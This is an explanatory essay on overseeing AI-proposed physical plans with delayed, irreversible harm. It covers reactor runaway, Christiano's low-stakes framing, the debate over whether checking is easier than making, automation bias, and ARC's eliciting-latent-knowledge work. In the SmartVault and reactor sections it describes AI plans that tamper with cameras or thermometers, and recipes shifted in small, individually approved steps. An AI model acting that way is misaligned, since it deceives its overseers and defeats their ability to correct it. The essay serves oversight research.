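# Overseeing superhuman plans whose physical consequences are delayed and irreversible

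## What makes a physical plan hard to oversee

AI systems increasingly choose physical actions as well as words, such as which reagents a laboratory robot mixes, how fast a pump feeds a chemical reactor, or what path a machine takes past the people near it. In most such settings, a person or institution must approve the system's proposals or can at least stop them. This kind of human oversight is a basic idea in AI safety. It assumes that the person can tell roughly what a proposal will do, that somebody will notice if it goes wrong, and that there will still be time to fix it. Physical plans can violate all three assumptions at once.

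A *plan* is a sequence of physical actions that an AI system proposes, or a controller (a program that chooses actions from sensor readings as it runs). The *overseer* is whoever must approve, pause or stop the plan, which might mean a shift supervisor or a national regulator. The *delay* is the time between an action and the first observation that would reveal its harm. It depends on both the physics and the instruments, so a better sensor can shorten it. A plan is *irreversible* if nobody can restore the earlier state at acceptable cost. People can disagree about what cost is acceptable, since a company can replace poisoned soil if it is willing to pay. The *point of no return* is the moment after which no available action prevents the harm, whether or not anyone can see the harm yet. It also depends on equipment, so a plant that can dump a tank of cold water into a reactor reaches it later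 than the same plant without the tank.

A physical plan is hard to oversee when three problems combine: the overseer predicts the plan's results less well than the system does, the evidence comes late, and the damage can't be undone. Any one of these alone is usually manageable. A chess program predicts the course of a game better than its opponent, but a lost game harms nobody. A new paint may take ten years to peel, but the owner can then repaint. Demolishing a building can't be undone, but engineers predict the result well and see it within seconds. The combination is harder to manage because each problem removes the usual remedy for another. An overseer who can't judge a plan in advance would normally try it and watch the results, but this helps little if the evidence arrives after it is too late to prevent or reverse the damage.

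### Where AI already predicts better than people

The clearest physical case is forecasting the paths of hurricanes. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's weather model had predicted the positions of that season's storms more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days ahead. It was the model's second season in the lead. In October, the model predicted the time of Hurricane Isaias's landfall in Florida to within a few hours, three days beforehand, while the two main physics-based systems put it at least a day too late (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*).

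The DeepMind model's lead in forecasting a storm's track doesn't extend to its strength, where Lowry found the model only level with the official forecasts. The AI model from the European weather centre (ECMWF) predicted strength less accurately than a simple climate average would have. A correction reduced its error to about 11 knots, and ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that the corrected model performed about the same as DeepMind's and the official US forecasts. Dan Brown, the operations chief at the Hurricane Center, said in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can also "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Hurricane Center specialists still decide which models to trust for a given storm and how to blend them.

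The model works from a grid of 28 by 28 km, far coarser than forecasters thought necessary for predicting a storm's strength, and Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) calls the reason for its accuracy an open research question. Forecasters therefore trust it on its record, without being able to follow its reasoning. They can do this because hurricane forecasts are unusually easy to oversee. The outcome of every five-day forecast is known in five days, and a bad forecast does not alter the storm.

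Less data exists on events without precedent, which account for much of the worst physical harm. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes studies that reached opposite conclusions. One found AI models worse than physics-based ones on record heat, cold and wind, and another found them slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) scored probabilities rather than single best guesses, and its AI models missed far fewer heat records than the leading physics-based system. This is good evidence for AI on heat, but it also shows how much the scoring method matters, even in a field with far more data than most overseers will ever have.

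AI agents can only partly predict the results of laboratory experiments in chemistry and biology. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the full set-up of real experiments, a computer, web access and eight hours, and asked them to rank the candidates by the result the laboratory would measure. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. On the public tasks, the thirteen agent configurations averaged between 0.227 and 0.478. Letting one model reason for nearly five times as long did not raise its score. The agents also agreed with one another more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33), so a second AI's agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

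The averages hide large differences between properties. Every configuration ranked one set of unpublished battery electrolytes almost perfectly by electrical conductivity, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. When ranking the same electrolytes by the range of voltage they withstand, the configurations scored between −0.55 and 0.07, which is chance or worse. An overseer who trusted the system's voltage predictions because its conductivity predictions were accurate would have made a serious mistake.

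People are not clearly better than models at this kind of prediction, but they may be better at judging which of their predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments. The models answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they judged unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they judged highly predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence. Newer models may be better at judging their own predictions. If they are not, a system's confidence gives an overseer little help in telling its good predictions from its bad ones.

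Some AI systems get basic physics wrong. A *world model* is a mathematical or learned description of how a physical system responds to actions, and developers increasingly present video generators as world models. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull et al., 2026) tested six of them on footage that stopped at the instant a hand let go of an object. Runway's and Google's models nearly always made the object fall, but typically only after it had hung in the air for 1.73 and 0.94 seconds respectively, whereas the entire real fall took 0.20 seconds. Those two models saw only a single frame, which may explain part of the delay. Another model, Cosmos-Predict-2.5, never made the object fall in 48 attempts.

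### A reactor that reads normal

Suppose an AI system writes the recipe for a chemical reactor. The 1,000-litre vessel already contains one reagent. A cooling jacket keeps the contents at 60°C while a pump adds the full charge of a second reagent at a steady rate over two hours. The reaction would warm the mixture by 120°C if the whole charge reacted and no heat escaped. At 110°C, the mixture starts to decompose in a second, dangerous reaction.

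Chemical engineers add a reagent slowly like this so that it reacts about as fast as it arrives. Westerterp wrote in a study of such reactors that safety depends on avoiding any strong build-up of unreacted material. If the reaction is slow to start, the pump keeps running and reagent collects in the vessel, but almost no heat appears because almost nothing is reacting.

A safety lecture at Masaryk University (2020) gives the standard formula for the temperature that the mix can reach if cooling fails:

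MTSR = Tp + Xac × ΔTad

MTSR stands for the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction. Tp is the process temperature, Xac is the share of the charge that has accumulated unreacted, and ΔTad is the temperature rise if the whole charge reacted with no heat escaping. In this reactor, each minute of dosing without reaction adds 0.83% of the charge to the unreacted material, which raises the MTSR by one degree.

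| Minutes of dosing | Charge accumulated | Thermometer | Temperature in store if dosing stops now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 60°C | 70°C |
| 30 | 25% | 60°C | 90°C |
| 50 | 41.7% | 60°C | 110°C |
| 70 | 58.3% | 60°C | 130°C |
| 120 | 100% | 60°C | 180°C |

At 50 minutes the thermometer still reads 60°C, but the vessel holds enough unreacted material to heat its contents to 110°C. Stopping the pump no longer helps, because the reagent is already inside.

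The calculation neglects cooling and treats the heat capacity of the mix as constant. A working jacket would remove some of the heat and push the point of no return past 50 minutes, by an amount that depends on how violently the reaction finally starts. If cooling fails, neglecting it is nearly accurate, because a large vessel has little surface area for its volume and behaves like a perfectly insulated flask, according to the trade magazine Industria Química. A small flask of the same mix loses heat easily and might never show the problem. Cooling can fail because of a power cut or because someone forgot to start the stirrer, according to an accident bulletin from the European Commission's research centre, the JRC.

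The reactor also shows that an overseer's common sense can be wrong. Cooling slows the reaction, so more reagent accumulates, and Westerterp found that slight overcooling can lead to overheating later. A supervisor who asked the AI system to lower the temperature "to be safe" could make the point of no return arrive sooner.

Something close to this happened in Germany in 1993. Workers were adding caustic soda in methanol to a 36-cubic-metre reactor, a step that normally took five hours and needed cooling. AIChE's *What If Your Agitator Fails?* (2018) reports that this batch needed steam heating to stay warm because the stirrer was off and the reagents had not mixed. According to the French accident database ARIA, which appears to describe the same event, the foreman ordered the reactor cooled after a sample looked wrong. The technician sent to cool it saw that the stirrer was off and switched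 it back on. The accumulated reagents mixed, the temperature jumped from 95°C to 155°C, and the safety valves opened.

Gustin (2002) dates the accident to 22 February, at Hoechst's plant in Griesheim, and reports no injuries but very high costs for the company. Until the technician switched on the stirrer, the staff could probably still have prevented the accident by leaving it off and dealing with the unmixed reagents some other way. Switching it on looked like the repair, but after that no one could prevent the accident.

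### When correction comes in time

Putting a plan right after it has started works only if

detection time + response time < time to the point of no return.

Detection time runs from the action until a person or device recognises the harm. It cannot be shorter than the delay, and it is often longer because people have to notice a reading and believe it. Response time runs from recognition until the correction takes effect. The time on the right-hand side, like detection time, starts at the action.

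In the reactor, the valve must be shut within 50 minutes of the start of dosing. If operators need ten minutes to confirm a fault and shut the valve, they must recognise the problem within 40 minutes. Operators who rely on the thermometer will recognise it too late, however attentive they are. If the reaction starts at 60 minutes, the temperature first rises when half the charge is already in the reactor, unreacted, and the mix can reach 120°C.

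Suppose the same operators had a heat balance, which compares the heat the jacket removes with the heat the recipe should be producing. After 15 minutes, it would show a shortfall equivalent to 15 degrees of warming. Adding the ten minutes gives a total of 25, comfortably inside the limit. An automatic limit on dosing could act even sooner. Cruder evidence was available at Griesheim, where a batch that should have needed cooling was taking steam.

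Quicker detection brings more false alarms. Lowry notes that the Hurricane Center deliberately gives up some accuracy for steadiness, since officials order evacuations based on its forecasts. Its forecasters wait to see whether a shift is a real trend before they move the official track far. That is sensible when a storm is five days out, but in the reactor, waiting for one more reading uses up some of the 40 minutes.

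The overseer also has to predict roughly where the point of no return lies. Someone can work out the 50 minutes only because laboratory tests have measured the heat of the reaction and the temperature at which the mixture decomposes. If an AI system proposes a mixture that nobody has tested, the overseer may not know the right-hand side of the condition. If the condition fails, oversight depends entirely on judging the plan before it starts, and the overseer may be worse at that than the system.

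### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described the opposite case, in which late correction is good enough. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

In his formal version, the system makes T decisions in a row. The value of a choice is the expected value of the result if the system makes that choice and then behaves perfectly ever after, and ρ is the largest difference that a single decision can make to this value. Because the later decisions are assumed to be perfect, a mistake counts toward ρ only to the extent that they can't repair it, so ρ in effect measures irreversible loss. The latency k is the number of decisions that pass before the developers can retrain on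 the results of an earlier one. The low-stakes goal is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what a perfectly aligned system would have achieved, where O(…) means "at most some fixed multiple of".

The square root comes from the theory of online learning, in which a system keeps training on each result as it arrives. The total shortfall is the sum, over all the decisions, of the gap between the aligned choice and the actual one. If the training problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with a single lowest level), standard training keeps that sum from growing faster than √T, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, and for that case Christiano offers a heuristic argument, not a proof, that training that misses the best model will also handicap the aligned system used for comparison. If he is right, a change in circumstances matters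 much less than one might fear, because the system does badly only until retraining catches up, which adds little to the total shortfall.

How small depends on ρk, the damage that the system can do before retraining. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions a day, each of which can lose at most £1,000. If feedback takes ten days, the system makes 1,000 decisions before the first correction and could lose up to £1 million. If feedback takes five years, the same system makes 182,500 decisions and could lose up to £182.5 million.

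The full bound is harsher. If the hidden multiple is one, the average shortfall per decision is ρk/√T, which drops below ρ only when T exceeds k². With ten-day feedback, that takes a million decisions, or about 27 years. With five-year feedback, it takes roughly 900,000 years. The bound is only an upper limit on the shortfall, so a real system might learn far faster, but with feedback this slow the bound guarantees almost nothing.

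The reactor is also not low-stakes, but for a different reason, ρ. A single decision to keep the pump running can destroy the plant, even though every batch gives feedback within hours.

Christiano concedes that nobody can compute the true value of each decision, partly because the best choice may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. He therefore aims only for a system that does as well as the aligned one in expectation, judged on what one could know at the time. That is reasonable, but for physical plans it leaves the overseer to judge expected consequences without waiting to see the real ones.

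He also denies that low stakes make a system safe. Even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, he argues, things can gradually go badly wrong if people can't understand the pieces. In the reactor, suppose the AI system lowers the temperature by a tenth of a degree with each batch and cites slightly better purity. No single change is large enough to justify a meeting, but each one slows the reaction a little and leaves a little more reagent unreacted. After enough batches, the supervisor has approved a recipe that nobody would have accepted if it had been proposed all at once.

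## Whether people can check a plan they could not have made

If correction would come too late, the overseer has to judge a plan before it starts. An overseer who could have written the plan can judge it by working through it. It is less clear how an overseer can judge a plan that nobody on the staff could have written.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that inspecting such a plan can't settle whether it is safe. He makes the case in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI that surpasses people, which MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, has on its website. The argument has four premises:

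1. The system examines options that people never think of, so they can't run through the possibilities in their heads.
2. A plan has its effects by way of the real world, which nobody fully understands.
3. A plan that people could not have made relies on at least one fact they lack, namely that these actions lead to that result.
4. Someone who doesn't know the relevant laws of nature can't work out the result even from a complete design. If you showed people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner, Yudkowsky writes, they would not understand why the air comes out cold.

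He concludes that people can't tell from the system's output whether the consequences will be good.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. An overseer who can't predict all the results of a plan may still be able to rule out some bad ones. A thirteenth-century builder could weigh the air conditioner and tell whether a shelf would hold it, but would have no reason to suspect that touching a bare wire could be fatal.

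Yudkowsky is also writing about extreme cases, in which a system that may be trying to fool its overseers proposes something powerful enough to change the course of history. He accepts that people could foresee all the effects of a plan if the system that made it were much weaker than they are in the relevant field. Most reactor recipes and robot paths fall between these two cases.

### Harm that the system never considers

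John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a version of the argument that doesn't assume the AI is deceptive. He says people drove the Hawaii chaff flower to extinction because they were building things nearby and weren't thinking about the flower. An AI system that designs a fusion generator might likewise not consider how the generator affects the people around it. An overseer who could read all of the system's thoughts would find nothing alarming, and would have to predict the harm without the system's help.

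Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, replied that overseers could ask the system direct questions, every five minutes if necessary, such as whether people will be happy with the outcome of the action it has just proposed. He thinks a misaligned system would usually be able to answer correctly well before it was powerful enough to kill everyone by accident. A wrong answer would then probably be deliberate, so the system would be thinking about deception after all.

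Wentworth answered that perhaps nobody will ask the system. If somebody does, it may produce the text that usually follows such a question, without using its own predictions. Researchers call the task of extracting those predictions *eliciting latent knowledge*. Wentworth worries most that people don't know what to ask. Asking whether they will be happy, for example, would not reveal harms they wouldn't notice.

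In a chemical plant, the value of asking the system about hazards depends on what its world model covers. Suppose the system has predicted that reagent will build up in the reactor but hasn't mentioned this because its instructions concern only purity. A direct question should reveal the buildup if the system answers honestly. But if the mixture can also decompose in a way that no one has measured and that the world model leaves out, even an honest system will wrongly answer that the plan is safe. The agents that Tu and colleagues tested ranked some electrolytes so poorly that such omissions can't be rare.

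### Easier to check, but how easy?

In 2022, Paul Christiano called Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check such proposals probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. For example, a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains the known observations far more easily than they could have invented the theory. Checking that someone has built a good quantum computer is much easier than building one.

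The quantum computer is the example closest to a physical plan. Christiano says his claim is completely clear if the checker can run experiments on the finished machine. He thinks it is almost certainly true if the checker has only the design and the manufacturing process, but adds that he has less first-hand experience with that case. The overseer of an irreversible plan is in that weaker position, because running the plan can't be undone.

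Others dispute that checking work is easier than doing it. As a counterexample, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years. Wentworth argued that in most fields the hard part is knowing what to pay attention to, and that this takes the same expertise as doing the work.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traced most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to one about how easy it is to check things. He wrote that if he closely studied almost any object in his house, he would find a flaw he would gladly have paid to avoid. He had never noticed these flaws, so manufacturers had no reason to fix them. Several readers objected that Christiano claims only that checking is *easier* than producing, not that it is easy. One pointed out that anybody can tell that a water bottle is watertight without knowing how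 to make one. Wentworth replied that a single hard-to-check property is enough to cause disaster if survival depends on it.

Wentworth's reply is hard to rebut for irreversible plans, because safety depends on how many bad plans get through. Suppose one plan in 100 is dangerous, and the overseer catches 95% of those with a fraction of the effort needed to write a plan. At ten plans a day, a dangerous one gets through about every 200 days. That rate might be tolerable for paint, but not for a reactor that can explode.

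### The air-conditioner test

Wentworth and Christiano had already tried to settle part of their dispute using a real machine, an air conditioner. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Wentworth described the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, a portable unit with 4.7 stars out of 5. It takes air from the room, heats it and blows it out of the window through a single hose, so warm outdoor air leaks in to replace it. A second hose, which would feed outdoor air to the hot side of the machine instead, costs about $20. Wentworth found no review that mentioned the leak, even among those with one star. He took this as a model of how serious defects survive in AI and other industries.

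Christiano replied that the defect was real but modest. Each unit of air that leaves through the hose carries heat out, in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. The outdoor air that replaces it brings heat back, in proportion to how much hotter the outdoors is than the room. The share of the cooling that the leak wastes is therefore

(outdoor − indoor) / (exhaust − indoor).

The loss is 5/27, or just under a fifth, when it is 32°C outdoors, 27°C in the room and 54°C at the exhaust. Christiano put the typical loss at 25% to 30%.

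Published tests didn't settle the matter. The review site Wirecutter had tested one machine with one hose and with two and found little difference, but it measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine. The official US efficiency rating does count heat that leaks in from outdoors, but about 80% of its weight comes from a test in which the outdoor air is only 1.6°C warmer than the room, so very little heat can leak in.

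Wentworth therefore decided to fit a cardboard second hose to his own single-hose unit, and published his plan in *Preregistration* (2022). He would measure how much cooler than the outdoors his bedroom became once the temperatures had settled. He expected this gap to be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and most likely double. Christiano expected it to be 33% to 43% larger. Wentworth (2022), in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, reported these gaps:

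| | One hose | Two hoses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fan | 11.4°C | 12.6°C | 10% |
| High fan | 10.4°C | 12.3°C | 19% |
| Machine off | 7.3°C | – | – |

Both forecasters were wrong, and the last row suggests why. Even with the air conditioner off, the bedroom was 7.3°C cooler than the outdoors. Wentworth thinks cooler neighbouring rooms probably kept it cool, and that it was also slow to warm up. Most of the gap he had planned to measure therefore had nothing to do with the air conditioner.

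He then compared the high-fan runs with the room's temperature when the machine was off. By that measure, the machine cooled the room by 1.4°C with one hose and by twice as much, 2.8°C, with two. Christiano's formula also supported this result once Wentworth used the measured temperatures in it, because the exhaust was only about 37°C, far cooler than Christiano had guessed.

Wentworth warns readers to be suspicious of this second analysis, because he chose it after seeing the data. The result also depends on how one makes the correction. Subtracting the 7.3°C gap from the two high-fan gaps leaves 3.1°C and 5.0°C, a factor of about 1.6. Christiano said that the test barely changed his estimate, but he raised it to 35–40%, a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, after considering humidity. He also found that his original figure had rested on two errors that cancelled out, and guessed that his reasoning about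 AI contained many similar errors.

The test is weak evidence of how often people overlook serious defects. Wentworth picked an example that suited his case, and said beforehand that being right about it would not prove much. The buyers may also have got what they wanted. The machine cooled the room to about 19°C. One reader found that only three of 694 models at a Dutch retailer had two hoses, in a country where people need cooling only a few days a year. People also have less reason to look for a defect that wastes electricity than for one that could burn the house down.

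The test is more useful as evidence of how hard checking is. Wentworth had the machine in front of him, the physics was simple, and results came within hours, yet he still chose a measure that mostly captured something other than what he meant to measure. A reader had questioned that measure in advance, though for a different reason. An easy second run with the machine off revealed the mistake, but the overseer of an irreversible plan may not get a second run.

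### Properties that don't require the planner's foresight

An overseer can check some properties of a plan without understanding it. The reactor described earlier runs at 60°C and must stay below 110°C, and reacting its full charge could heat the mixture by 120°C. If the AI system proposes a batch with only 40% of that charge, the mixture can reach at most 60 + 0.4 × 120 = 108°C. This holds for any dosing schedule, even if the cooling and the stirrer fail. The overseer doesn't need to know why the system chose the recipe, because conservation of energy sets the limit.

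Geometry allows similar checks. A robot arm that reaches 1.3 metres can't touch someone standing 1.5 metres from its base, whatever path it takes.

Checks like these work because they cover every plan of a certain kind, so the overseer doesn't have to predict what this particular plan will do. They require an exact limit and measurements that don't come from the system that wrote the plan. For some properties, the system can also supply a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. But these checks also reject good plans along with bad ones. A plant that uses 40% of the charge makes less than half as much product per batch.

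These checks also depend on someone having thought of the right things to include. An energy calculation leaves out any reaction that nobody has measured. A robot arm that is too short to reach a person 1.5 metres away can reach them if it is holding a half-metre pipe.

Open-ended properties, such as "this product will do no serious harm", are much harder to check because nobody can list everything they cover. Around 1930, chemists introduced CFC gases as refrigerants after correctly finding that they weren't flammable or poisonous. They had no reason to check whether the gases would affect ozone. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there.

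One reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* explains why such surprises mainly affect the checker. People who make something can stay within what they understand, but a checker has to evaluate whatever they are given. An overseer can recover some of that advantage by accepting only plans that use familiar reagents in vessels the plant has already tested. But this also rules out unfamiliar options, which may have been the reason for using the AI system.

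### How people control systems with delays

Even a plan that passes its checks needs someone to watch it, and delays make people surprisingly bad at this. In 1989, John Sterman of MIT published *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, an experiment with the beer distribution game. The players run a supply chain and try to keep total costs low. Each orders beer from the next player up the chain and waits for it to arrive. Customers buy four cases per period and then, without warning, switch to eight. That one change caused large swings in the players' orders and stocks. They reacted to the stock they could see and gave too little weight to the beer they had ordered but not yet received.

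A simplified example shows how this happens. A shop aims to keep 12 cases on the shelf, and deliveries take three weeks. In week 1, demand doubles from four cases a week to eight. One manager orders each week's sales plus any shortfall from the 12. Another also counts the cases on order and aims to have 24 on the way, which is three weeks of sales at the new rate.

| Week | Shelf, ignoring cases on order | Shelf, counting cases on order |
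|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 7 | 32 | 12 |
| 9 | 24 | 12 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 |

In week 3, the first manager sees an empty shelf and orders 20 more cases, although 28 are already on the way. Reactor operators make the same mistake when they see little heat and add reagent faster.

People also misjudge accumulation when nothing is delayed and all the data is in front of them. In another of Sterman's tasks, MIT graduate students looked at a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute over half an hour. *Building Blocks of Dynamic Systems* reports that 94% correctly answered two questions that only required reading the graph, but only 42% could say when the store held the most people and when it held the fewest. The store is fullest when the two lines cross, because until then more people are entering than leaving. In a similar task, 36%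 of students correctly sketched the level of water in a bathtub from its inflow and outflow.

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) ran a series of experiments and concluded in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* that trouble with graphs, unfamiliarity with the setting and a lack of motivation do not explain the students' failures. If they are right, a control room that displays the dosing rate and the reaction rate gives operators the kind of problem that most of the students failed. It would be safer to calculate and display the amount of unreacted material.

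Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, studied how people control a system that gets worse while they wait. In his simulation, players acted as fire chiefs and sent units across a map to fight a spreading forest fire. When he delayed the units' reports, the players did worse. They didn't compensate by letting the units make more decisions themselves, although the simulation allowed it. If the burning area doubles every ten minutes, a 20-minute-old report shows a quarter of the present fire, so a chief who sends only enough units for the reported fire sends far too few.

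### Xenon in a nuclear reactor

Nuclear reactors contain a hidden stock of this kind. When uranium atoms split, they produce iodine-135, half of which decays into xenon-135 every 6.6 hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons so strongly that enough of it can stop the chain reaction. Half of any amount of it decays in about 9.1 hours, and in a running reactor neutrons also destroy it. Leaving out the few per cent of xenon that fission produces directly, the amount changes at the rate

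dX/dt = aI − cX − bX.

I and X are the amounts of iodine and xenon, and the constants a and c are their decay rates. The rate at which neutrons destroy xenon, b, is proportional to the reactor's power.

When operators shut the reactor down, b falls almost to zero at once, but the iodine already in the fuel goes on turning into xenon for many hours. Suppose that at full power neutrons were destroying four xenon atoms for every one that decayed. The equation then gives these amounts:

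| Hours after shutdown | Xenon, relative to full power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 1.2 |
| 28 | 1.0 |

After a reactor shuts down, iodine in its fuel keeps decaying into xenon, which absorbs neutrons. For more than a day, the reactor is harder to start than it was at the moment of shutdown. To start it during that time, operators have to pull the control rods, which also absorb neutrons, further out than usual. If the power then rises, neutrons destroy the xenon faster than the iodine replaces it, which makes the power rise further. At Chernobyl in 1986, xenon built up after the operators reduced the power, and they withdrew most of the rods to keep the reactor running. This was one of several causes of the explosion.

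Engineers first met the problem in 1944, when the new B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, lost power within hours of starting up because its designers had not allowed for xenon. Engineers at DuPont, the company that built the reactor, had insisted on about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and the extra fuel was enough to overcome the xenon. A generous margin can therefore protect against a problem that nobody thought to check for, if the margin happens to cover that kind of problem.

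Reactor operators now routinely manage xenon using calculated curves like the one in the table. The people who did poorly in the experiments relied mostly on intuition, and an overseer with a good model of the delay should do much better.

### How approving plans affects the overseer

A good model helps only if the overseer keeps using it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an AI system gradually weakens people's ability to oversee it. People tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong (*automation bias*). They are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Users who must approve one step after another also stop paying close attention.

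Suppose a supervisor receives 50 plans a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Spending ten minutes on each plan would take more than eight hours a day, and the supervisor would see a dangerous one about once every 20 working days. On the other days, careful and careless reviews have the same result, and if the harm is delayed, they appear to have the same result even on the day a dangerous plan arrives.

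Skills also fade when people don't use them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practice, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker brain connectivity.

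Mitchell and colleagues' position paper mostly reports other people's findings, without giving the size of the effects. Much of the evidence on AI comes from programming and writing, so a plant manager can't use it to estimate how quickly operators will forget how to do a heat balance. Bainbridge's point probably applies at least as strongly in a plant, though, because programmers who use agents still see code every day, while operators may go years without a runaway reaction. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor oversight can reinforce itself. If developers train a system on its users' approvals, careless approvals teach it that bad plans are acceptable.

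Recommended precautions include pausing at important decisions, rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. Evidence that people defer to an answer they have already seen suggests another simple precaution, which is to have supervisors do their own calculation before they read the system's plan. A supervisor who has calculated that the reactor could reach 180°C, and then reads in the plan that it will peak at 75°C, has a clear reason to stop and ask why.

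## Asking the system what its plan will do

A supervisor whose own calculation contradicts the plan will want the system to explain. If the system predicts the plant better than the staff do, its honest answer may be the best evidence available before the plan starts. But it is hard to train a system to report what it predicts when the people training it can't check the answers that matter most.

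### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The building protects a diamond and has so many moving parts that only an AI system can operate it. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search then runs many sequences through the predictor. People can't follow most of the sequences, but they can watch the predicted footage and rate it. The system learns to imitate their ratings and carries out the sequence whose predicted footage scores best.

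Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it but leave a fake in its place, or alter the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The footage looks equally good, so these sequences score equally well, and the search can choose one without any intention to deceive. Yet the predictor must represent the theft somewhere, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. This knowledge is *latent*, meaning it is inside the predictor but missing from its output. If people could ask whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding the trick.

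A chemical plant has the same weakness wherever a plan can affect an instrument. For example, a recipe might send cold liquid past the thermometer, so that it reads 60°C while the rest of the vessel is much hotter.

### Why easy questions don't settle it

The obvious approach is to attach a *reporter*, a part that answers questions, to the predictor and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's own estimate of where the diamond is into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and answers with that.

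| Is the diamond in the room? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off on camera | No | No | Yes |
| A thief covers the camera clumsily and takes it | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and nobody could tell | No | Yes | No |

The reporters give different answers only in the last case, and people can't include that case in the training data because they would label it wrongly. Both reporters score perfectly on everything else, so training doesn't favor the honest one. If people occasionally mislabel cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

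### Attempted repairs

ARC looks for a training method that works even in the worst case, so it discards a method as soon as someone describes a possible situation in which the method fails.

One idea is to install extra sensors, never ask the predictor to predict their readings, and show those readings only to the people who label the training cases. The labelers would then catch some tampering that the main camera misses. ARC's counterexample is a better human simulator, which predicts the readings of all the sensors and then infers what a person would conclude from them. The system might detect the new sensors, or guess their positions from what the owners did in the past. The owners could keep such clues out of the training data, or install the sensors after training. That would help in a plant, provided later plans don't give the system a chance to find the sensors.

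Another idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose a person could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only a few of the others sees nothing wrong, so training would penalise a reporter that imitates this observer. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 would pass, but it would still miss a trick that relies on a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

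Developers could also penalise the reporter for complexity. This might favour a translator over a human simulator, because a simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But if the predictor represents the room as individual atoms, a dictionary that can identify a diamond among them might be more complex than a model of a person. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computing time, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. They couldn't rule out that some training set would make this penalty work, but they didn't have one.

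These counterexamples show that each repair could fail, without showing how likely that is. For a plant manager, the likelihood matters more.

### Whether a reading has its normal cause

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes asking instead whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. The picture usually stays the same because light is reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a perfect copy between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief matched the original. If researchers could explain how the predictor normally concludes that the camera will show a diamond, they could flag cases in which that explanation no longer holds.

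The reactor described earlier shows why asking the system is appealing. The reactor's thermometer reads 60°C whether the jacket is removing the reaction's heat, which is safe, or the reaction has failed to start, which is dangerous. The reading is ambiguous even though nobody has tampered with anything.

One practical drawback is that a new recipe may be unusual in many harmless ways. The idea also depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC was still working on when it published the proposal. ARC thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would be impossible.

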